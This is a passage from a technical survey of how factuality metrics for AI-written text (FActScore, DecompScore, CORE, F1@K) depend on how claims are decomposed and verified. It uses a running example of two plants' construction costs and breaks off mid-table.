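Internal conclusions still get some scrutiny from a separate judge, which scores the whole report on 101 items covering the accuracy of calculations and gaps in reasoning. The judge is given the question, the report and guidance from experts, but not the cited pages. That is enough to catch "50% more", because both costs are in the report. In principle, it is sensible to check the premises and the arithmetic separately. But because the judge scores the report as a whole, one wrong percentage may have little effect even if the judge detects it.

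### Tracing a conclusion to its premises

A verifier that combines sources can also go wrong by adding a premise that none of them contains. The two costs are enough to conclude that Plant B cost 30% more, but "Plant B cost 30% more per tonne of output" follows only if the plants produce the same amount. A lenient verifier might accept the second claim without evidence that output was equal.

The judge can spot the mistake more easily if it can see what supports each conclusion. *CompareDR* represents a report as a network of claims, conditions and support relations, linked to passages in the text. When comparing two reports, the judge can ask for a check on a particular claim or premise. The program looks at the cited pages first, runs a limited search if they are not enough, and returns its findings and how much of the claim they support.

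The program checks only claims that could affect the judgement, so it focuses on the conclusions readers care about, whereas FActScore gives every fact equal weight. But all 98 of CompareDR's criteria for reasoning compare one report with another, so a report with a faulty inference can win if the other is worse.

The evaluator agreed with human readers on the outcome for 69 of 80 pairs of reports. That figure measures agreement about whole reports, so it gives little indication of how reliably the judge notices a missing premise.

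### How citations pass from a sentence to its facts

Writers usually put citations at the end of a sentence. When a decomposer splits the sentence, the evaluator has to decide which citations go with which facts. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, every atomic fact inherits all the citations of its sentence. Recall is the share of facts that the full set of citations entails. Precision is the share of fact-citation pairs in which the citation is relevant to the fact.

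Suppose one sentence states both costs and the 30% conclusion, and cites sources 1 and 2 at the end. Splitting it produces three facts, and giving each fact both citations produces six fact-citation pairs. Recall is 100%, because the two sources together entail all three facts. Precision is only 67%, even though the writer cited exactly the right sources, because two of the six pairs are irrelevant. Plant A's cost doesn't need source 2, and plant B's cost doesn't need source 1.

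The result can be worse because the paper describes a relevant citation both as one that is necessary for supporting the fact and as one that supports it. A judge might apply the second description to each citation alone, and then neither source would count as relevant to the conclusion.

| How facts receive citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact gets both, and relevant means necessary | 100% | 67% |
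| Each fact gets both, and relevant means sufficient alone | 100% | 33% |
| Each fact gets only one | 67% | 67% |
| Each fact gets exactly those it needs | 100% | 100% |

A claim inferred from several sources fails if it is checked against only one of them, because a premise is missing. Checking every fact against all the cited sources avoids this but can miss misplaced citations. For example, a writer might cite source 2 for plant A's cost and source 1 for plant B's, when each source covers the other plant. Both costs would pass against the pooled sources, but a reader who followed either citation would find the wrong plant.

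Chen and colleagues avoid a fixed rule by having the extraction model list the web addresses for each claim. This could give every claim exactly the citations it needs. But when a conclusion at the end of a sentence also relies on a source cited in the middle, the model has to list that source too.

The multimodal evaluator has a filter that may remove a conclusion before any of this happens. The filter keeps only sentences about things a person can observe in the video, audio or figures, so that the evaluator doesn't penalise reasoning for lacking citations. One sentence it discards begins with "Therefore". It would probably remove the 30% conclusion if that had its own sentence, but could keep it in a sentence that also states the costs. On 580 human-labelled sentences, the best version of the filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 84.2%.

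### When extra evidence doesn't help

Giving the verifier every source ensures that no premise is missing, but it also adds irrelevant text. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri et al., 2026) tests whether it is better to match evidence to each part of a claim. The study used 399 complex Twitter rumours from PHEMEPlus, a dataset that links rumours about news events to articles published around the same time. FActScore's splitting method, followed by manual review, produced 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each one true, false or unverified, and marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label.

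The language model Qwen3-14B then classified each whole rumour as true or false. The researchers varied the evidence they gave it and whether they also included the annotators' labels for the sub-claims.

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.5643 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated for each, plus correct labels | 0.5872 |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence, plus correct labels | 0.6268 |
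| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated for each, no labels | 0.5808 |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence, no labels | 0.5485 |

Splitting with matched evidence improved F1 by 0.0625, but this required people to select the evidence sentences and supply the correct verdict for every sub-claim. With matched evidence but without those verdicts, the model did worse than it did without splitting.

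Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on claims with six to ten sources each from MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset. The model received all the evidence after every sub-claim and no labels. Splitting reduced F1 from 0.7550 to 0.6878. On COVID-Fact, which has one source per claim, splitting made no significant difference in the same setup.

The labels and datasets also differed, so the gain on PHEMEPlus and the loss on MMM-Fact don't directly compare matched with pooled evidence. MMM-Fact claims had about two sub-claims each, so the model read the same six to ten sources roughly twice, which may explain some of the loss.

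Splitting claims lowered performance on MMM-Fact even though every sub-claim came with all the available evidence, so no conclusion was separated from its premises. For a claim that needs several sources, a better approach is probably to select a few passages that together include every premise. For the 30% conclusion, that means one sentence from each source.

Matched evidence can come from several sources. Akhter and colleagues let annotators mark as many sentences as a label required. By contrast, an automatic system that finds the single best passage for each fact would still miss one of the two problems. The F1 scores cover all the rumours together, so they don't show how the different setups affected joint claims.

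### Experts and automatic checkers on research reports

Finding the right evidence is especially hard for technical reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check sentences from AI-written reports in their own fields. The specialists used the wider literature as well as the cited sources, because reports often contain uncited claims that combine several documents. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the sentences, and the specialists, working without AI help, judged 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

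That figure doesn't measure the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims. The benchmark's test set has 143 hidden claims, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The specialists' result suggests they accepted many plausible errors. Some of the planted errors, such as reversing cause and effect or merging separate facts into a misleading claim, resemble faulty joint conclusions.

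The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers in three rounds, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct AI verdict, and incorrect verdicts misled them on 2.8%. People seem much better at assessing evidence they are given than at finding it all themselves.

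Huang and colleagues used the final labels to compare automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
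| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

Few claims in research reports are stated outright in a single source passage, so SAFE and VeriScore, which rely on search snippets, reject most of the supported claims. GPT Researcher gathers more material by searching repeatedly, but Huang and colleagues found that such agents accept "fuzzy topical support". GPT Researcher's scores imply that it accepted roughly three quarters of the unsupported claims.

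DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, searches widely, summarises the documents it finds, and then queries each document about specific details in the claim. It costs about $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduces this to $0.21 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists reviewed verdicts from versions of it in two of the three labelling rounds.

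### The case for checking one source at a time

The main argument for strict single-source checks is that a verifier given several sources may repeat the writer's unjustified inference. Suppose source 1 reports that plant B stands on marshland, source 2 reports that it went over budget, and the writer claims that the marsh caused the overrun. A single-source check should reject the claim, because neither source links the marsh to the overrun. A verifier given both sources may accept the claim because the link is plausible. The mistake is hard to spot later, because each cited page contains part of the claim.

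GPT Researcher's results show that this concern is realistic. Even people with relevant expertise missed many of DeepFact's planted errors, so an automatic verifier is unlikely to catch every false connection. Verdicts from strict checks are also easy to review, since a reader can open one page and look for the claim.

But a strict check can still be inaccurate. In Huang and colleagues' test, SAFE rejected about 59% of the supported claims, and a quarter of the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval considers several documents and had higher precision than SAFE. So a verifier can read more evidence without becoming lenient, provided it looks for the details the claim depends on.

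Strictness is also easier to justify for some conclusions than for others. Anyone who has both costs can check the 30% figure, so rejecting it for lack of a single source achieves little. Strictness is easier to justify for the marsh, because the sources don't establish whether one fact caused the other, and general knowledge can easily fill that gap.

A verifier could distinguish the two cases by finding a passage for each premise, checking each passage separately, and then judging whether the conclusion follows from those premises alone. The 30% conclusion would pass because it follows by division from figures in two passages. The claim about the marsh would fail because no passage says that the ground affected the cost.

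## How the splitting method changes the factuality score

Two evaluators that use the same sources and verifier can still give the same text different scores if their decomposers split it into different facts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues measured how large the difference is. They took 6,000 biographies, covering 500 people for each of 12 language models, split each one in several ways, and scored every version with FActScore.

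### Six ways to split the same biographies

The texts came from Min and colleagues' 2023 data. A version of GPT-3.5 followed the prompts, and the same verifier, based on the small LLaMA model, checked every list against Wikipedia, so only the splitting method varied.

| Method | How it splits a sentence |
|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | A short instruction and eight worked examples, one of them picked because it resembles the sentence |
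| Chen prompt, from a 2023 paper by Sihao Chen and others | FActScore's examples, with an instruction to split as much as possible and add nothing |
| WiCE prompt, from a dataset of Wikipedia claims | Six examples of its own, which split less finely |
| Prompt with a parse | Two of FActScore's examples, plus a grammatical analysis of each sentence |
| PredPatt | Fixed rules pick out each verb or description with the words that belong to it, and GPT-3.5 turns the fragments into sentences |
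| Russellian prompt | Eight examples that the researchers split by hand |

Wanner and colleagues wrote the Russellian prompt themselves. In Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism, an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work, treats events as things too. On this view, "Plant B opened in Leeds in 2019" contains three facts about an opening: it was plant B's, it happened in Leeds, and it happened in 2019. Wanner and colleagues rewrote all 21 of FActScore's worked examples so that each fact gives either a property of one thing or a relation between two.

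This theory counts events as individuals, so a causal link between two events could be an atomic fact. Wanner and colleagues did not test whether the prompt preserves such links.

### How far the scores moved

The averages in the table cover all 12 models. The last two columns give the scores for the two strongest.

| Method | Facts per biography | Average FActScore | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
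| Russellian prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Prompt with a parse | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |

The five prompts gave averages within 2.3 percentage points of each other. PredPatt's average was about ten points lower, partly because its rules produce claims that would not appear in an encyclopedia. For example, it extracted "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

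Splitting text more finely did not consistently raise or lower the score. The Russellian and WiCE prompts have the same average score, although one produced more than twice as many facts as the other. The number of worked examples also had little effect. When Wanner and colleagues cut the fixed examples in FActScore's prompt from seven to one, the average stayed at 35.3%.

The 12 models ranked in the same order under four of the six splitting methods. The WiCE prompt swapped two pairs of adjacent models, and PredPatt moved GPT-4 from first to third. The ranking is this stable only if every model's text goes through the same decomposer. An evaluator who took GPT-4's score from the Russellian prompt (51.1%) and ChatGPT's from the FActScore prompt (52.2%) would wrongly rank ChatGPT above GPT-4.

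A coarse split can trigger a penalty meant for short answers, which may explain the swaps under WiCE's prompt better than the quality of WiCE's facts does. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) note in *MedScore* that FActScore's program lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten facts. WiCE's prompt extracted only about 11 facts per biography from the three Alpaca models, so many of their biographies must have fallen below ten. These models lost three to six points compared with FActScore's prompt, more than any other model, and both swaps involve an Alpaca model dropping a place.

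On biographies, the choice of verifier can affect the factuality score more than the choice of prompt. Lage and Ostermann list two sets of scores from Min and colleagues that use the same decomposer but different verifiers. GPT-4 scored 73.1% in the first set and 59.9% in the second. It led ChatGPT by 1.5 points in the first and trailed it by half a point in the second.

### Larger differences on medical answers

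The closest test with newer models is MedScore, a checker for medical answers. Huang and colleagues collected 300 patient questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and had a large Llama model rewrite the answers in a chatbot's style. They then split the rewritten answers with FActScore's prompt, their own new prompt and VeriScore's extractor. They ran the two prompts on GPT-4o-mini and used VeriScore's own trained model for its extractor. The table gives the scores against medical literature and GPT-4o's own knowledge.

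| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Score against medical literature | Score against GPT-4o's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 28.6 | 45.3% | 32.0% |
| MedScore's prompt | 13.6 | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 65.2% | 81.9% |

Scores for the same answers differ by 20 points in one column and 50 in the other, depending on the splitting method. Unlike most biographies, medical answers contain sympathy, advice and conditional statements, and FActScore's prompt turns all of these into facts. According to one answer, a doctor might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore's prompt extracted "The tests are rare" from this, although it was only a condition. Two annotators checked three answers by hand and found that only 14 of the 75 facts from FActScore's prompt were valid, compared with 28 of the 39 from MedScore's.

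VeriScore's higher scores do not mean that it split the answers better. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and Huang and colleagues left such answers out of its average. On a second set of answers, written by members of the public, VeriScore scored 56.2% on the medical literature, compared with 61.3% for MedScore's prompt.

### DecompScore

If the score depends on the decomposer, evaluators need a way to choose one. Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of atomic facts per passage that the original sentences support. For a set T of passages,

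DecompScore = (1/|T|) × (the total number of extracted facts that their own sentences support)

The verifier is the same as in FActScore, but it reads the sentence that the fact came from instead of Wikipedia.

| Method | DecompScore | Share of facts supported by their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Russellian prompt | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| Chen prompt | 32.1 | 97.2% |
| FActScore's prompt | 31.7 | 97.2% |
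| PredPatt | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| Prompt with a parse | 27.1 | 93.9% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.0 | 98.1% |

A decomposer gets a high DecompScore if it produces many facts and invents few. In practice, the number of facts affects the score most, because coherence differs little between the prompts. WiCE's prompt, for example, has the highest coherence but the lowest DecompScore. Wanner and colleagues prefer the Russellian prompt because it produces many facts with good coherence and, in the two sentences they examined closely, good coverage.

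DecompScore has no way of recording a lost relation as an error. Take the sentence "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A because it stands on marshland":

| Facts in the list | DecompScore |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence, unsplit | 1 |
| The extra cost and the marshland, without the cause | 2 |
| The extra cost, the marshland and the cause | 3 |
| The extra cost and the marshland, plus "Plant A is a plant" and "Plant B is a plant" | 4 |

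Dropping the cause lowers the score by one point compared with the best list, but adding two trivial facts more than offsets this loss. The list without the cause also scores higher than the unsplit sentence, even though only the unsplit sentence includes the report's causal claim. Because there is no reference list, a low count could mean either that the decomposer lost something or that the passage contained little information.

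Repetition raises DecompScore in the same way. Magomere and colleagues asked people to rate the output of four decomposers without telling them which was which. The facts from FActScore's prompt were about as complete as those from the best methods, but were rated close to zero for uniqueness. Each near-copy would add a point to DecompScore as long as the original sentence supports it.

*DecMetrics*, a later set of quality measures, scores completeness and correctness separately, so a decomposer cannot make up for an omission by adding more correct facts.

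### What filtering can and can't fix

Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every fact that the original sentence does not support before calculating the score. This is sensible because it stops an evaluator from blaming the writer for claims that the decomposer added. But the filter can only remove facts, so it cannot restore information that the decomposer left out. If the decomposer dropped "because" from the marshland sentence, both remaining facts would pass and the causal link would still be missing.

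When a fact is missing a condition, the filter can remove it without restoring the original claim. "Plant B would have cost $45m" does not follow from "On dry ground, plant B would have cost $45m", so a strict verifier should delete it. The evaluator then checks neither claim.

The filter can also delete a relation that the decomposer preserved. Suppose a report says, "Plant B stands on marshland. This made it 30% more expensive than plant A." A good decomposer would extract from the second sentence that the marshland raised the cost. The filter's verifier receives only the second sentence, which doesn't mention marshland, so it might reject the fact.

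The filter removed few facts per biography: 1.2 of 43.5 from the Russellian lists, 0.2 from WiCE's and 4 from PredPatt's. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual check of 410 claims from a recent decomposer, which left even less to remove. One claim misstated the original answer, and 13 needed context to make sense.

The average scores rose by about two to four points after filtering, and some rose much more. ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9% with FActScore's prompt, although the filter removed only about 2% of its facts. Even if all of those facts had been unsupported, removing them would have raised the overall share of supported facts by only about one point.

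Refusals probably explain much of ChatGPT's increase. The data includes replies in which a model says it has no information about the person, and these count as biographies with a very low score. If the filter removes every fact from such a reply, the reply may drop out of the average. The penalty for short lists may also be missing from the filtered scores. With WiCE's prompt, Alpaca 65B rose from 42.8% to 47.0% after losing only 0.1 facts per biography. The increases are therefore poor evidence of how much error the decomposers introduced.

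### How splitting dilutes a failed conclusion

Even when the list of facts is coherent, splitting a text more finely can raise its score and obscure an important mistake. If k of a text's n claims fail, its factual precision is 1 − k/n. Suppose a report contains two false inferential claims and is otherwise correct. If the decomposer produces 20 facts, the report scores 18/20, or 90%. If a finer decomposer produces 40 facts, the report scores 38/40, or 95%.

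The report and its mistakes are the same in both cases. The extra facts come from the background material, because descriptions and lists split easily, while "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" remains one fact. The WiCE and Russellian prompts extracted 20.2 and 43.5 facts from the same biographies, so doubling the number is realistic. An evaluator who accepts reports above 92% would reject this one with the first decomposer and accept it with the second.

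Dilution also helps when the verifier wrongly rejects a sound conclusion because it checks the conclusion against only one source. The error lowers the score less when the list contains many other facts.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured dilution directly in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then made two altered versions of every answer. One version falsified the most important piece of information, and the other left it out. For example, one falsified answer calls Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

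The table covers the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer. "Vital precision" is the study's own measure, and it counts only facts labelled vital. A model labels each fact by how important it is for answering the question, whether or not the fact is true.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact falsified | Key fact left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
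| Answers with at least one unsupported vital fact | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

Getting the question wrong lowered FActScore by only six points, or about 1.3 more unsupported facts in an average answer of about 22 facts. Vital precision fell four times as much. The all-or-nothing measure in the last row changed the most, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered answers, so it is too sensitive to identify a bad answer by itself.

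Importance weights would help with a false conclusion if the reader asked for that conclusion, but not if the decomposer had dropped it. That case resembles the last column, where every measure is about as good as for the original answer because a missing fact cannot receive a label. A thousand of the questions come from HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, but the published averages combine them with ordinary trivia questions.

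The score also depends on how an evaluator assigns the weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) derives them from reference answers by several strong models, giving a fact more weight when more of the models mention it. This suits well-known facts better than new conclusions. If all the models report both plants' costs but only one compares them, the 30% figure gets a low weight, even though it may be the most useful claim in the report.

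### Finer splitting also raises F1@K

SAFE's F1@K combines precision with recall, so it might seem to correct for the number of facts. But its recall term is the number of supported facts, S, divided by the target number K. If the text has n facts in all and S is not above K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(n + K)

Suppose K is 40 and one decomposer splits a text into 25 facts, of which 20 are supported. A second decomposer splits the same text into 40 facts, of which 32 are supported.

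| Decomposer | Precision | Recall | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser: 20 of 25 supported | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.615 |
| Finer: 32 of 40 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The text contains no more information in the second row than in the first. Its precision is unchanged, but its recall is higher because recall counts facts, and this raises F1@K. The factor of 1.6 is realistic, since FActScore's prompt produced 1.6 times as many facts as WiCE's on the biographies.

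Real differences between models can be this large. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark that also covers SAFE's test set, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 92.8% and an F1@64 of 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo had an F1@64 of 95.0. By the F1@64 formula, Haiku averaged about 39 supported facts per answer. If a decomposer split only Haiku's answers into 1.6 times as many facts at the same precision, Haiku would have about 62 supported facts per answer and an F1@64 of about 95.

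The choice of K has a large effect too. GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0 becomes 66.4 when K is 178 instead of 64.

Song and colleagues reduce the problem by setting K to a median taken from the answers themselves. If a finer decomposer multiplies every count by 1.6, K rises from 40 to 64 and the example text scores 64/104, or 0.615, the same as before. This works only if evaluators recalculate K whenever they change the decomposer, and only if the new decomposer multiplies every model's counts by the same factor. Evaluators also need to agree on which facts to count. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted facts, while *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported facts, which gives a smaller K and a higher score.

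Some researchers avoid the constant K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims next to precision. This is more transparent, but the number still depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the model receives a list of claims to include in its text, so K is the length of the list. A conclusion that combines two claims on the list does not raise recall, because it isn't on the list.

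### How CORE selects facts

A writer can also raise the score by filling a text with easy facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, wrote example biographies that either state the obvious or repeat one safe fact in different words. They had a model produce many more in the same style, then trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 on the results to write this way. They compared FActScore with and without CORE, a step that selects facts before verification.

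| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2 output that contains almost no information scores 28 points higher than a normal Mistral biography. Finer splitting doesn't prevent this. With the Russellian prompt, the obvious Mistral biographies still scored 75.9%, against 53.9% for the normal ones. Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in some biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals on FActScore, but they didn't when CORE selected the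 facts first.

CORE gives each fact c a weight for how informative it is:

w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) for any h in H

H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A model estimates P(c | h), the probability of fact c given a statement h from that list. An obvious fact has a probability near 1, so its weight is near 0, while a surprising fact has a high weight.

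CORE then chooses the set of facts with the highest total weight in which no fact entails another and at least a fixed share of the facts follow from the sentences they came from. The verifier checks only the chosen facts, and each counts equally.

The weights determine what happens when a list contains both a claim and its parts. CORE keeps the whole claim c₁ instead of its parts c₂ and c₃ if w(c₁) > w(c₂) + w(c₃), which is the same as

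P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃)

where all the probabilities are conditional on H. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a writer who claims that a coin landed on both heads and tails. Checking the two halves separately would give 50%, but CORE keeps the impossible combination and gives 0%.

### Would CORE keep an inferred conclusion?

CORE should usually keep a numerical conclusion. None of the facts "plant A cost $40m", "plant B cost $52m" and "plant B cost 30% more than plant A" entails another, so all three can stay. The two costs together entail the conclusion, which makes it strictly redundant, but CORE compares facts only in pairs and doesn't detect this. A version of CORE that tested groups of facts would remove every deductive conclusion whose premises are also in the text.

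CORE can also reduce dilution, because it deletes repeated background facts and keeps the conclusion. In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues applied it to the output of several splitting methods and had an average of 19 to 25 facts left, whichever method they used. Two failed conclusions would then lower the score by about 8 to 11 points with any of these methods. On ordinary biographies, CORE changed most scores by less than two points.

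Causal conclusions are less secure. Suppose the decomposer extracts "plant B cost more because it stands on marshland" as well as its two halves. The full claim entails both halves, so CORE must choose between the claim and the halves. Suppose also that a plant has a 0.3 chance of costing more and a 0.1 chance of standing on marshland. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.03, but say it is 0.06 because building on marshes tends to be expensive.

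If the marsh is to blame in 40% of the cases where both halves are true, the full claim has a probability of 0.024, which is below 0.03, so CORE keeps it. If the marsh is to blame in 60% of those cases, the probability is 0.036, and CORE keeps the halves instead, which removes the causal link. So CORE tends to discard the causal claims that sound most plausible, which are also the ones a verifier is most likely to misjudge by relying on its general knowledge.

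CORE also doesn't generally separate valid claims from invalid ones. In the MedScore study, Huang and colleagues applied it to the claims from their own prompt, and it removed about 40% of them. In the three answers they checked by hand, CORE deleted nine valid claims and four invalid ones, so the share of valid claims barely changed, from 28 of 39 (72%) to 19 of 26 (73%).

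## Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

The choice of splitting method can move a factuality score by 20 points, but that doesn't show which score is more accurate. To test whether splitting improves verdicts, researchers need texts that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. They can then run the same verifier on each text whole and in pieces, and count how often each result matches the label. A higher FActScore or DecompScore is not evidence of better verdicts. The veterinary audit, in which Kartáč and colleagues corrected faulty splits and the scores barely changed, doesn't show whether verdicts improved either.

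Most of these tests report balanced accuracy, which here is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. A checker that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 50%.

### Early tests that disagreed

In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that splitting usually helped. Their dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles those sentences cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into about three parts, a T5 language model scored each part for support, and the researchers combined the scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. The table shows results for two sizes of T5 that had not been trained on WiCE.

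| Dataset | Smaller T5, whole | Smaller T5, split | Larger T5, whole | Larger T5, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| FRANK (summaries) | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The smaller model gained 4.1 points on average and the larger one 1.3. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that simpler questions help a less capable model more. The test also favoured splitting because it used only the 500 longest claims from VitaminC and from PAWS.

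Another of their results shows why easier questions may not produce better verdicts. When GPT-4 received the right evidence sentences, it judged 92% of the parts correctly but only 77% of the whole claims. But if each claim had three parts and the errors were independent, GPT-4 would get all three parts right only 78% of the time, which is about as often as it judged whole claims correctly.

*MiniCheck* (2024) used the same splitting prompt on ten datasets, one of which already consisted of atomic facts, and accepted a claim only if the verifier accepted every part. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. Among seven smaller verifiers, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear improvement, but notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding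 evidence, which this test supplied.

*DecMetrics* (2025) repeated the test with a decomposer trained to produce complete, correct and distinct facts. All seven smaller verifiers did worse than without splitting. The best of them fell from 74.7% to 72.4%, and two others lost about six points. The paper attributes the decrease to the rule that every part must pass, since one fact that is hard to verify can cause a correct claim to be rejected. But *MiniCheck* used the same rule, and every verifier did better with its splits. So the new decomposer must be part of the cause, even though 99% of its facts were correct by *DecMetrics*'s own measure.

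The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on how a verifier ranks claims, while balanced accuracy depends on which claims score above a fixed threshold. Splitting could improve the ranking and still push many correct claims below the threshold.

### Four datasets and three verifiers

In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024, revised 2025), Hu, Long and Wang try to explain why such results disagree. They use WiCE and three other datasets. ClaimDecomp contains political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, FELM contains ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, and BingChat contains longer answers from Bing Chat, averaging about 350 tokens.

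GPT-4o-mini split the texts with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. For each whole text and each part, the program retrieved three Wikipedia articles (for WiCE) or ten Google results (for the other datasets). The verifiers were AlignScore, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. Hu and colleagues did not use GPT-4o-mini as a verifier on WiCE because its prompt was written for Google results. The table gives balanced accuracy.

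| Dataset | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.80 | 52.17 | 56.26 | 56.87 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.01 | 74.74 | 76.81 | 71.11 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.38 | 53.93 | 55.17 | 56.52 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.50 | 59.34 | 59.22 | 56.72 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.43 | 59.37 | 58.19 | 58.06 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.87 | 56.11 | 50.98 | 54.52 |
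| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.84 | 58.97 | 58.81 | 56.29 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.28 | 67.28 | 64.42 | 57.86 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.24 | 51.76 | 54.57 | 53.04 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.23 | 56.94 | 50.48 | 50.69 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.59 | 54.20 | 55.91 | 49.64 |

Splitting improved 17 of the 33 results and worsened about as many. AlignScore improved in 11 of 12 cases, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. FActScore's prompt, which splits most finely, lowered the accuracy of MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini on every dataset.

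Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. They note that FELM reported the same pattern earlier, with splitting helping ChatGPT and hurting GPT-4.

A weak verifier can improve with splitting and still be inaccurate. AlignScore was close to guessing on whole texts, and its best result after splitting was only 56.87%. Splitting can also make a weak verifier worse. In the *MiniCheck* test, the verifier with the lowest accuracy on whole claims lost the most from splitting.

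The choice of decomposer can also change the result. When Hu and colleagues split the texts with Llama-3.1-8B, the overall trends were similar, but FActScore's prompt now raised MiniCheck's accuracy on ClaimDecomp from 59.50% to 61.52%.

### Accepting more claims without judging them better

Splitting can change how many texts a verifier accepts without making it better at telling supported texts from unsupported ones. The next table shows the effect of splitting with FActScore's prompt in three of the tests. The rejection rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

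| Test | Supported texts accepted, whole → split | Unsupported texts rejected, whole → split |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck on WiCE | 73% → 53% | 87% → 89% |
| MiniCheck on FELM | 38% → 81% | 75% → 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini on FELM | 79% → 47% | 52% → 68% |

On FELM, the same splits made MiniCheck much more lenient and GPT-4o-mini much stricter. MiniCheck's F1 rose from 48.1 to 67.5, which Hu and colleagues call a great improvement, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly. F1 in this test does not count correct rejections, so a checker that accepted every answer in FELM would score 70.0.

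On WiCE, almost all of MiniCheck's loss came from rejecting supported claims. We would expect this if splitting gives a correct claim more chances to fail.

### Errors that change the verdict

To find out what goes wrong, Hu and colleagues read cases in which the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They identified four types of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
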